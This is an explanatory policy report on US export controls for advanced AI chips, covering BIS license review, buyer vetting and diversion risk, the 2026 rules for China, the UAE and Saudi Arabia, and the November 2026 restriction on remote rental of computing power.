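| Review by other departments | Each department recommends approval or denial | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official | 14 days, plus 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority | 11 days, plus 5 to appeal |
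| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 days, plus 5 to appeal |
| President | The President | None given |

An application must be decided or sent to the President within 90 days. In practice it can take much longer, because BIS doesn't count the time it spends waiting for answers from the applicant, assurances from a foreign government or the result of a visit to the buyer. A department that misses its 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection, so a sale can go through because a reviewer was too busy to respond.

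Commerce has an advantage in this procedure because it receives the application, chairs the Operating Committee and can settle a dispute alone if no other department appeals. The other departments also can't object to something they haven't seen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has urged BIS to give them all relevant information and to consult them before it changes a license's conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*.

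BIS sets a review policy for each kind of sale, which determines where reviewers start. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why the sale deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, which BIS adopted for certain China-bound chips in January 2026, officials begin without a stated leaning.

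Officials also review exports to Malaysia case by case. They consider the effect on American security and foreign policy, how well Malaysia's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. Much of this concerns the Malaysian government, so a careful buyer can do little to improve its chances. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it writes to the applicant with its reasons and any changes that might make the application acceptable, and the applicant has 20 days to reply.

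### Preapproval

A company that regularly buys the same controlled goods can ask BIS to vet it once instead of at every sale. If BIS grants it validated end-user status, exporters can ship specified items to its specified sites without individual licenses. BIS looks at whether the company's record is exclusively civilian, whether it has followed American rules in the past and whether it will admit American inspectors. The committee has 30 days to decide after receiving a complete application, according to CustomsMobile. It must vote unanimously to grant the status but needs only a majority to withdraw it. The Entity List's voting rules also favor caution, since adding a company takes a majority and removing one takes a unanimous vote.

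BIS has mostly used this program for factories in China and India. In November 2026 it abolished the separate data center version it had created in 2024 but kept the general program.

A company that passes vetting can still lose the status because American industrial policy has changed. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from the Chinese chip factories of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. It argued that the arrangement gave foreign manufacturers an advantage over American ones, and did not accuse either company of diverting anything.

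### Germany, Japan and China as exporters

Other exporting countries also start from the buyer's declaration, but they divide the work differently between companies and officials. In Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) decides on licenses and usually asks for a signed end-use certificate. A company that wants to export listed goods must name a member of its top management who is personally responsible for compliance. Under EU law, an exporter that knows unlisted goods are meant for a weapons program must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license, whereas an American exporter with the same knowledge automatically needs one.

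Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry publishes a Foreign End User List of organizations that it suspects of involvement with weapons of mass destruction. A Japanese exporter that sells one of them goods that are not on the export control list must still apply for a license, unless it is clear that the goods will not be used for such weapons. The ministry provides a checklist for deciding this, with questions much like the American red flags. Exporters therefore use more of their own judgment under the Japanese list than under the US Entity List.

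China asks foreign buyers for much the same promises that other countries ask of Chinese buyers. Under its Export Control Law of 2020, the Ministry of Commerce requires a certificate from the end user or the end user's government. The end user must also promise not to change the end use or pass the goods on without the ministry's permission. Since December 2024 the ministry has kept a watch list, similar to the US Unverified List, of foreign buyers that fail to cooperate with its checks. Its rare-earth controls, announced in October 2025 and later suspended, also included a 50 percent ownership test like the American one.

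### Why intentions are hard to observe

All these procedures gather facts about a buyer to predict its conduct, and the prediction can be wrong even when the facts are correct.

A buyer who plans to divert chips knows something the exporter doesn't. Economists call the result adverse selection, in which the side with hidden information is most eager to trade when the trade is worst for the other side. George Akerlof described it in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) using used cars, whose sellers know which ones are defective. In export licensing, the buyer has the hidden information. Smugglers also look for the supplier or country with the weakest checks, so an exporter known for asking few questions will attract more than its share of them.

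A buyer can also be honest when it signs and change its mind later. Suppose the Malaysian operator's local customers leave and a Chinese company offers twice the rent for the same server. The operator would keep the extra income, while others would bear most of the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Interviewing the buyer before shipment can't uncover a plan that doesn't exist yet, so the remedies have to come after delivery, through monitoring and penalties.

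Finally, a buyer that still intends to keep its promises may lose control of the chips because its government orders it to hand over data, computing time or the machines themselves. Its managers may not foresee such an order, so questioning them reveals little. Vetters can learn more by checking the country's laws, who owns the company and whether anyone has successfully refused such an order.

Even direct questioning can leave a case unresolved for more than a year. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In June 2025, the department's agents visited with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The criminal investigation was still open 17 months later, in November 2026, and the suspicion remains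 unproven. A license reviewer has far less time and normally works from documents.

### Does military-civil fusion make civilian promises worthless?

The problem of compulsion comes up most often with China, because of a policy called military-civil fusion. It is meant to make civilian companies, universities and technology more useful to the armed forces, and military technology more useful to the economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission under his leadership to direct it. American critics of chip sales often conclude that a Chinese company's promise of civilian use gives no assurance.

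Chinese law gives this view some support. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Article 8 requires this work to respect their rights, but a company would struggle to enforce those rights in courts that answer to the Party.

A buyer that looks like an ordinary private technology company may well have a military customer. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Most of the organizations that had won at least two contracts were companies with no reported state ownership, and many of these companies were young.

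In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials often described military-civil fusion as a fact when it was still an ambition. Private companies that want military work face security requirements and competition from state-owned arms makers. If every Chinese company already did whatever the army wanted, the government would have less need for a campaign to bring companies and the army together.

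The contract studies count the companies that sell to the military, but not the much larger number that don't. The sales they record are also voluntary, so the studies don't show how often Chinese authorities compel a civilian company to give up computing power. There is little public evidence of how often this happens, although such orders would probably stay secret.

Reviewers can learn something about a Chinese buyer's own plans from its assurance of civilian use, which helps them distinguish a video-game studio from a missile institute. But the assurance cannot bind the Chinese state. All governments can compel companies to some extent, but a company in China has less chance of resisting in court or in public.

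How much the remaining risk matters depends on how many chips are involved. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu found 97 individual AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records, nearly all designed by American companies. No realistic vetting system can stop a military from getting so few chips. A cluster of tens of thousands is much harder to obtain or redirect unnoticed, so a buyer's promise about how it will use one is easier to check.

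American policy is also inconsistent with the strong claim. Reviewing chip exports to China case by case would make little sense if officials thought no Chinese buyer's assurance had any value, though commercial and diplomatic aims may also explain the move to such reviews.

### How much does a check tell an official?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies apply for licenses and 5 percent of them would divert the goods. A useful but imperfect check flags 60 percent of the diverters and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest companies.

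| | Would divert | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A flag raises the probability of diversion from 5 percent to 24 percent (30/125), while a pass lowers it to about 2 percent (20/875). The check clearly separates applicants by risk, but about three-quarters of the flagged companies are honest, and 20 diverters pass.

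Whether to approve a company depends on how much harm a diversion would do compared with the benefit of an honest sale, so two officials who agree on how likely a buyer is to divert can still disagree about the license. Among the companies that passed, there are about 43 honest ones for each diverter (855/20), so approving them all makes sense if one diversion does less than 43 times as much harm as one honest sale does good. Among flagged companies, the threshold is only about 3 (95/30). An official who thinks a diversion does 10 times as much harm as an honest sale does good should therefore approve the companies that passed and refuse the flagged ones. One who thinks it does 100 times as much should refuse them all, which amounts to a presumption of denial.

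The results also depend heavily on the assumed share of applicants who would divert. If that share is 20 percent, a flagged applicant has a 60 percent probability of diverting, and one who passes still has a 10 percent probability. Nobody knows the real share for AI chips, because successful diverters do not appear in the records.

Counting companies can also understate the danger. If the 20 diverters that passed each order five times as many chips as an honest company, they receive more than 10 percent of the chips shipped to companies that passed.

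A second check may add almost nothing, because a well-prepared front company uses the same false owner and business plan for both. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, passing both would lower the probability of diversion to about 1 percent. Smugglers also register companies with more plausible names once they know that BIS looks for bakeries buying supercomputers.

### Signals that cost something

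A signed statement can't prove that a buyer's intentions are honest, because a dishonest buyer can sign the same one. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) used the example of education as a signal to employers to explain how actions can provide evidence that words can't. An action separates honest buyers from dishonest ones if taking it in order to be believed is worthwhile only for honest buyers.

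An expensive requirement does not necessarily meet this condition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shipment of chips is worth $10 million to an honest buyer and $15 million to a smuggler, because customers who cannot buy legally pay extra. A $5 million fee would deter neither, and a $12 million fee would deter only the honest buyer. No flat fee can deter only the smuggler as long as the smuggler has more to gain.

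A deposit that the buyer loses if inspectors discover a diversion can work better. Say the deposit is $40 million, and inspectors catch half of all smugglers but wrongly accuse 5 percent of honest buyers. A smuggler's expected loss is $20 million, more than the $15 million it stands to gain, so it stays away. An honest buyer's expected loss is $2 million, and it still comes out ahead. If inspectors catch only one smuggler in five, the smuggler's expected loss falls to $8 million, and posing as honest becomes profitable. Willingness to post the deposit is therefore a sign of honesty only if inspections after delivery catch enough smugglers.

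The same test applies to what real buyers offer. A secure building costs an honest company and a smuggler about the same, so it is good evidence that the buyer can protect the chips but not that it wants to. An honest company loses some confidentiality by opening its customer records to inspectors, but a smuggler could be ruined. The Emirati AI company G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, which would have been a greater sacrifice for a company planning to keep working with China, provided that it could not quietly restore those ties later. Even a convincing signal is evidence only of the buyer's intentions at the time. A company could send one in good faith and later be ordered by its government to hand over its chips.

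## What must a buyer promise to get advanced chips?

A Chinese internet company and the UAE's defense ministry can both legally buy advanced American chips. Before the Chinese company receives any, its supplier must certify nine things to BIS, including that no military will use the chips. The Emirati ministry needs no license and can order much faster chips, even though it is buying for a military. BIS set the Chinese terms in January 2026 and the Emirati terms that July.

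### The terms for China

To qualify for case-by-case review under the January rule, a chip bound for China or Macau must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure, is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It often determines how fast a chip can run a trained AI model, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new piece of text.

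According to BIS, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A manufacturer therefore can't design a new chip for China that fits just under the ceilings, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip under earlier limits.

The new policy applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license for a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai, or for a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, may therefore find it easier to get chips for use in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur.

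Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect money on them. President Trump had announced that the government would receive 25 percent of the sales, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government instead charges a 25 percent import tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) describes.

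The table below sorts the nine certifications by what they mainly protect.

| What the applicant must certify or supply | Main concern |
|---|---|
| The number of these chips sold in the United States, and their specifications | US supply and performance |
| Exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them | US supply |
| Computing power sent to China is at most 50 percent of that shipped to US customers | US supply |
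| No military or weapons use, and no Entity List parties | End use |
| A description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks | End use |
| A list of remote users from China, Macau and six other countries | End use |
| Limits on renting out the chips and passing on models trained on them | End use |
| A description of the buyer's physical security | End use |
| Independent testing of every shipment in the United States | Performance |

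### Who may use the chips

Five of the nine certifications concern who will use the chips and for what. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must also confirm that no Entity List company is taking part in the sale or will get remote access. BIS has long counted national police forces as military users, so the ban on military use also covers them.

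A buyer that rents out computing power has further obligations covering models trained on the chips. It can't transfer such a model's weights to a user not listed in the license application unless BIS agrees. It also can't give a prohibited user remote access to the model.

These obligations are hard to reconcile with how some Chinese companies work. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes many of its models for anyone to download. If it trained a model on licensed chips and published the weights, the Chinese military could download them. On a plain reading, Alibaba would have transferred the weights to users not named in the license application, but BIS does not discuss publication in the rule.

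The exporter makes most of these certifications and has to collect the information from the buyer. That gives BIS an American company to punish if the information is false, although the exporter has no control over the data center after delivery. None of the nine certifications requires the buyer to admit American inspectors, but BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant claims by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

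### Conditions that protect American supply

Under the supply conditions, an exporter must show that selling to China will not delay an American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including models it can't sell to China at all. These conditions don't depend on the buyer's conduct, so a Chinese buyer with a perfect record could be unable to get chips because an American cloud company was waiting for a different product.

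The cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of all shipments of that chip to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the day it went on sale there. A chip with no such shipments therefore has a cap of zero. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers (an invented figure), it could send 500,000 to China and Macau, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion.

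The cap rises with American sales, so it limits China's share rather than the total computing power it can buy. BIS explained that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This reasoning is about national advantage, and it would apply even if BIS completely trusted the buyer.

The independent laboratory checks the chips but not the buyer. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do its testing there and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications, which should catch an exporter that ships a faster chip than it declared.

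### Does the H200 qualify?

BIS wrote the rule mainly for Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor design as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP is therefore also about 15,800. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* gives the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, or 4,800 GB/s.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
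|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each limit. The MI325X, which BIS also names as an example, comes within 1 percent of the TPP limit, so BIS probably set that limit to admit it. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, far exceeds both limits.

The January rule improved the H200's chances of getting a license but did not remove the need for one.

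When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the change, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Officials also seem to have hoped that Chinese companies would have less reason to develop their own chips if they could buy the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found the sales hard to justify, citing the buyers' ties to Chinese security services and the shortage of AI computing power in the United States (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). In principle, the certifications address both objections. The supply certification is easier to check because it concerns the exporter's own orders and deliveries, while the military-use certification depends on what happens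 inside Chinese companies that may have military customers.

### How many chips reached China?

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed sales to about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The Financial Times later put the limit at 100,000. Ten full allowances would total 750,000 to a million chips, which is an upper bound because Lenovo and Foxconn were among the ten as distributors.

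Few of these chips reached mainland China. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped only a very small quantity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each. By November several large internet companies had obtained about that many, while around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland.

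That permission had to come from Beijing, where the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, approves each purchase separately. The commission has told companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The American license did not require the chips to stay outside the mainland, because the Commerce Department has treated Hong Kong as part of China under export controls since 2020.

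Hong Kong can't use them all either. Tom's Hardware calculated that servers with 100,000 H200s need about 125 megawatts. At that rate, 600,000 would need 750 megawatts, but all of Hong Kong's data centers have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts.

Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It also reportedly worries that American officials could tamper with the H200s while they pass through the United States, a detour that lets Washington test the chips and collect its tariff.

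But China can't yet make enough chips. According to a leaked transcript, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder told investors he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000. Letting in a limited number of H200s would relieve the worst shortages while leaving most of the market to Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the quarter ending in October. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, far fewer than the number in Hong Kong. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

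The Chinese government limited the number of chips in mainland China far more than the US cap of 50 percent did. The end-use promises have had little testing, because most of the chips have not reached the buyers who would have to keep those promises.

### How G42 became an approved buyer

The UAE obtained its better terms over about two years, mostly through G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company once used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 the chairman of a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List.

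G42 had already begun to cut its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both the United States and China. Two months later G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. However, Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had held such investments, so he may still have ties to those companies.

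In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The two companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments, in what Microsoft described as the first binding agreement of its kind. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, which let an American company see some of G42's operations.

A wider agreement followed in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced a technology framework and a data-center campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. It also promised to invest in U.S. data centers at least as large as those it was building at home. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth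 going to G42 and the rest to American companies in the UAE.

The first large licenses came more slowly. Microsoft said that when the Biden administration left office, the company had permission to accumulate computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In September 2025 it received licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s measured by TPP. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

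In February 2026 G42 announced plans to develop an "assurance framework" for its American chips. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the plan included cryptographic tracking and verification of end users. He called it a possible model for other large companies. The framework was voluntary, and G42 had not shown that it worked.

### The July 2026 rule

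Five months later BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. It cited defense cooperation in the Federal Register, along with the trade, investment and export-control reasons discussed earlier. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS said the country had "played a key role" during Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran.

License-free access to advanced chips covers three kinds of recipient:

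- Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The approved recipients face no limit on chip performance and no cap tied to American sales. BIS wrote that their access would not compromise data center construction in the United States. It requires exporters to prove this for chips going to China, but not for chips going to these recipients. The general bans on weapons uses and prohibited users still apply.

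Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications, have no formal role. A company can also apply for an ordinary license. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS presumes approval of these applications, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

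G42 and Core42 have a condition of their own. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status.

BIS did not define "US company." G42 might satisfy the condition by registering in an American state, which would be a minor step, or it might have to sell a majority stake to American investors, which would end Emirati control of the UAE's leading AI company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale. In the same article, export control experts said they had never seen a condition worded like this one.

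### Saudi Arabia's terms

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave it the same allowance as G42, up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, and set the same general security and reporting requirements. The US and Saudi governments also signed an AI partnership that month, and Trump said he would designate Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally.

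BIS has not since issued a Saudi version of the July rule. Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4 and has no list of approved buyers. An American company such as Microsoft needs a license to send advanced chips to its own data center in Saudi Arabia but not to one in the UAE.

| | China and Macau | UAE, approved recipients | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| License needed? | Yes | No | Yes |
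| Ceiling on chip performance | 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | None | None in Humain's announced terms |
| Limit on quantity | 50 percent of US shipments | None in the July rule | 35,000 GB300 equivalents in Humain's first approval |
| Military buyers | Barred | Armed forces approved | Depends on the license |
| Main conditions on the buyer | Nine certifications from the exporter | General end-use bans; April 2027 expiry for G42 and Core42 | Security and reporting requirements |

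BIS has more control over each purchase under the Saudi arrangement, because it can adjust the quantity and conditions in the next license. In the UAE, it would have to change the approved list or let G42's approval expire.

Outsiders can read the Chinese conditions in full, but they know much of what the Gulf buyers G42 and Humain promised mainly from official summaries of licenses and agreements. These buyers may have accepted stricter security measures than the July rule suggests, but nobody outside the negotiations can compare their terms line by line with the Chinese ones.

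### What makes a promise binding?

A buyer who breaks a promise can face heavy penalties under American law. For willful violations of the export control laws, courts can impose up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a buyer diverts $10 million worth of chips and resells them at a profit of $5 million. The maximum civil penalty is $20 million, but if the chance of getting caught is one in five, the expected civil penalty is $4 million, which is less than the profit.

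The United States also has to be able to collect penalties from a buyer that breaks its promises. A Chinese company with no American assets can ignore a fine, although BIS can still cut off its supplies. G42 is more exposed because it has operations in the United States. Its subsidiary Core42 is expanding a data center in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased space in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). If G42 became a US company, American courts could more easily order it to hand over records or pay damages. Registering a subsidiary in Delaware would make little difference if the chips, the managers and the owners stayed in Abu Dhabi.

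Private contracts can include penalties too. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. It could then pursue G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts. But Microsoft would have to decide to bring a case against a company in which it had invested $1.5 billion.

#### Losing the next shipment

For a buyer that needs new chips every year, the prospect of losing them can matter more than a fine. It has a reason to keep its promise if

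p × δV ÷ (1 − δ) > G

Here G is the one-time gain from diversion, V is the yearly value of legal supply, and p is the chance that the exporter discovers the breach and ends supply for good. The discount factor, δ, is how much the buyer values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now.

Suppose legal supply is worth $1 billion a year to the buyer, the buyer values next year's benefit at 90 percent of this year's, and cheating carries a 30 percent chance of being discovered and cut off. All future supply is worth $9 billion, so the expected loss from cheating is $2.7 billion. The buyer should keep its promise unless it could gain more than that by cheating.

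Now suppose the buyer also thinks there is an even chance each year that Washington will permanently cut off its supply for reasons unrelated to the buyer's conduct. This halves δ to 0.45, and the expected loss falls to about $245 million. A threat to withhold future chips works only if the buyer believes that good behavior will keep them coming, so an exporter that often changes its rules weakens its own threat.

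The April 2027 deadline gives G42 a reason to handle the chips carefully if it expects BIS to renew its short approval in return. But the published condition concerns G42's nationality, not its security record, so a company could meet it with weak security or fail it despite flawless security.

The threat of withholding chips now has much less effect on China, because Beijing was already refusing most of them and Nvidia has stopped shipping them. The UAE depends far more on continued supply. EnterpriseAM notes that the UAE gets almost all of its advanced chips through Nvidia, that AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same American approvals, and that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training.

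Carrying out the threat would also harm US interests. The United States wants the $1.4 trillion in investment that the UAE has pledged, and it needs military bases in the region. Officials might therefore overlook a small breach or settle it privately. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring G42. She thinks the uncertainty will continue as long as the United States sees a commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

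#### American operators and government agreements

An American company that runs the data center can observe customers and keep records that the exporter would otherwise have to request. Its staff and headquarters are also subject to American law. These advantages were a large part of the case for the May 2025 plan, which would have sent most of the chips to American companies. But the operator still earns more by having more customers, so it has some of the same incentives as a local company. WilmerHale points out that BIS made no exception for American operators in the November 2026 rule, which restricted remote access by Chinese companies.

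An agreement between governments can cover things a company can't control, such as customs inspections and orders from the state. This is especially useful in the UAE, where the government has a large stake in technology companies. But the overlap between company and state also removes a check. If Sheikh Tahnoon's security officials wanted access to computing power at a company he chairs, its managers could hardly refuse. And if the US had a complaint about G42, it would have to take it to a government in which G42's chairman is one of the most powerful officials.

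Such an agreement also depends on each side's willingness to act on a breach, because no court is likely to order the UAE to expel a customer or the United States to deliver promised chips. The arrangement that seems hardest to break combines an American operator that can see a breach, a company with assets to lose and a government that expects future shipments. Microsoft's data centers in the UAE come close to this. G42's own data centers depend more on the company's promises and on American inspections.

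### The dispute over the Gulf deals

Critics of the Emirati deal worry most about China. G42 is building what would be the largest computing center outside the United States. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that the company could rent that capacity to Beijing, which would not require any chips to leave Abu Dhabi. G42's earlier ties to Chinese companies give that fear some basis, but they do not show that the company has broken any promise since 2024.

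Helberg responded that the UAE has acted when American officials raised concerns about transactions involving China. He added that such concerns arise with most American partners, including Canada. His account is evidence of cooperation, but he is an official defending his own government's policy, and he did not describe the transactions. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also called some of the criticism "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, as Combs reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

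Another objection concerns Trump's finances. In the July rule, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped found. MGX had invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency issued by a business linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

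The investment does not prove that anyone bought favorable treatment, and the UAE's military cooperation could also explain the rule as a whole. But BIS gave no specific reason for favoring MGX. It also left the Defense Department out of approvals for new Emirati buyers, which removes a reviewer that might have objected to a politically convenient decision.

Supporters argue that if the United States refuses to sell, the Gulf states will buy from China. Microsoft and Nvidia made this argument against the Biden administration's rules. The argument is weaker for the largest data centers than for smaller ones. In the transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Huawei's total capacity for 2026 was about 750,000 chips, and Chinese AI companies were already competing for them. If that figure is roughly right, Huawei could supply a Gulf ministry that wanted a few thousand chips, but it would struggle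 to replace Nvidia at a 5-gigawatt campus. So the United States could probably have asked for stricter terms without losing the sale.

The July rule could have included such a term on surveillance, but it has no specific condition against Emirati security agencies using their chips to monitor political opponents. The war with Iran has also put the data centers themselves at risk. Attacks in March 2026 hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore access to data stored only in one of its Emirati data center zones.

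## What happens when the chips are rented instead of sold?

A company that isn't allowed to buy an H100 can still rent one. The customer connects to a data center over a network, uploads its data and programs, and downloads the results, which may include a finished AI model. The chip stays in the data center, and the operator still owns it. Until recently, few restrictions kept Chinese companies from remotely using chips they couldn't legally buy.

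Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. But BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," according to WilmerHale. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka therefore needed a license to buy one H100, but apparently not to rent a thousand of them from a Japanese company.

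Data centers serving this demand grew quickly in Southeast Asia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips while renting them seemed legal.

Renting has one advantage for the exporting country, since an operator in Osaka can disconnect a customer within hours, whereas a chip delivered to Shanghai is out of reach. But a trained model is a file, so disconnecting a customer that has already downloaded one achieves little.

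### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip rentals on November 19, 2026, through its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" in this rule where others write "artificial intelligence."

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. China has by far the largest AI industry of the D:5 countries, which also include Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The rule applies to data centers in allied countries too, and no license exception is available.

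BIS justified the restriction by citing the risk that rented chips could help train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But with one exception, the license requirement depends on who the customer is rather than what it is doing, as it does for chip sales.

Reviewers consider the applications case by case. If a Chinese insurer tried to buy the chips for its Osaka office instead of renting them, BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Renting is therefore still easier, at least under the written rules.

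An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The link can be digital, so the buildings can be in different countries. Two unlinked sites could apparently each supply 700 H100s to the same customer, but using them together to train one model would probably link them.

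### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

National Law Review uses a TPP of 15,832 for each H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 95 servers, or 760 chips, are enough to exceed it. With Nvidia's newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough. As chips get faster, fewer will be needed to exceed the threshold, unless BIS raises it.

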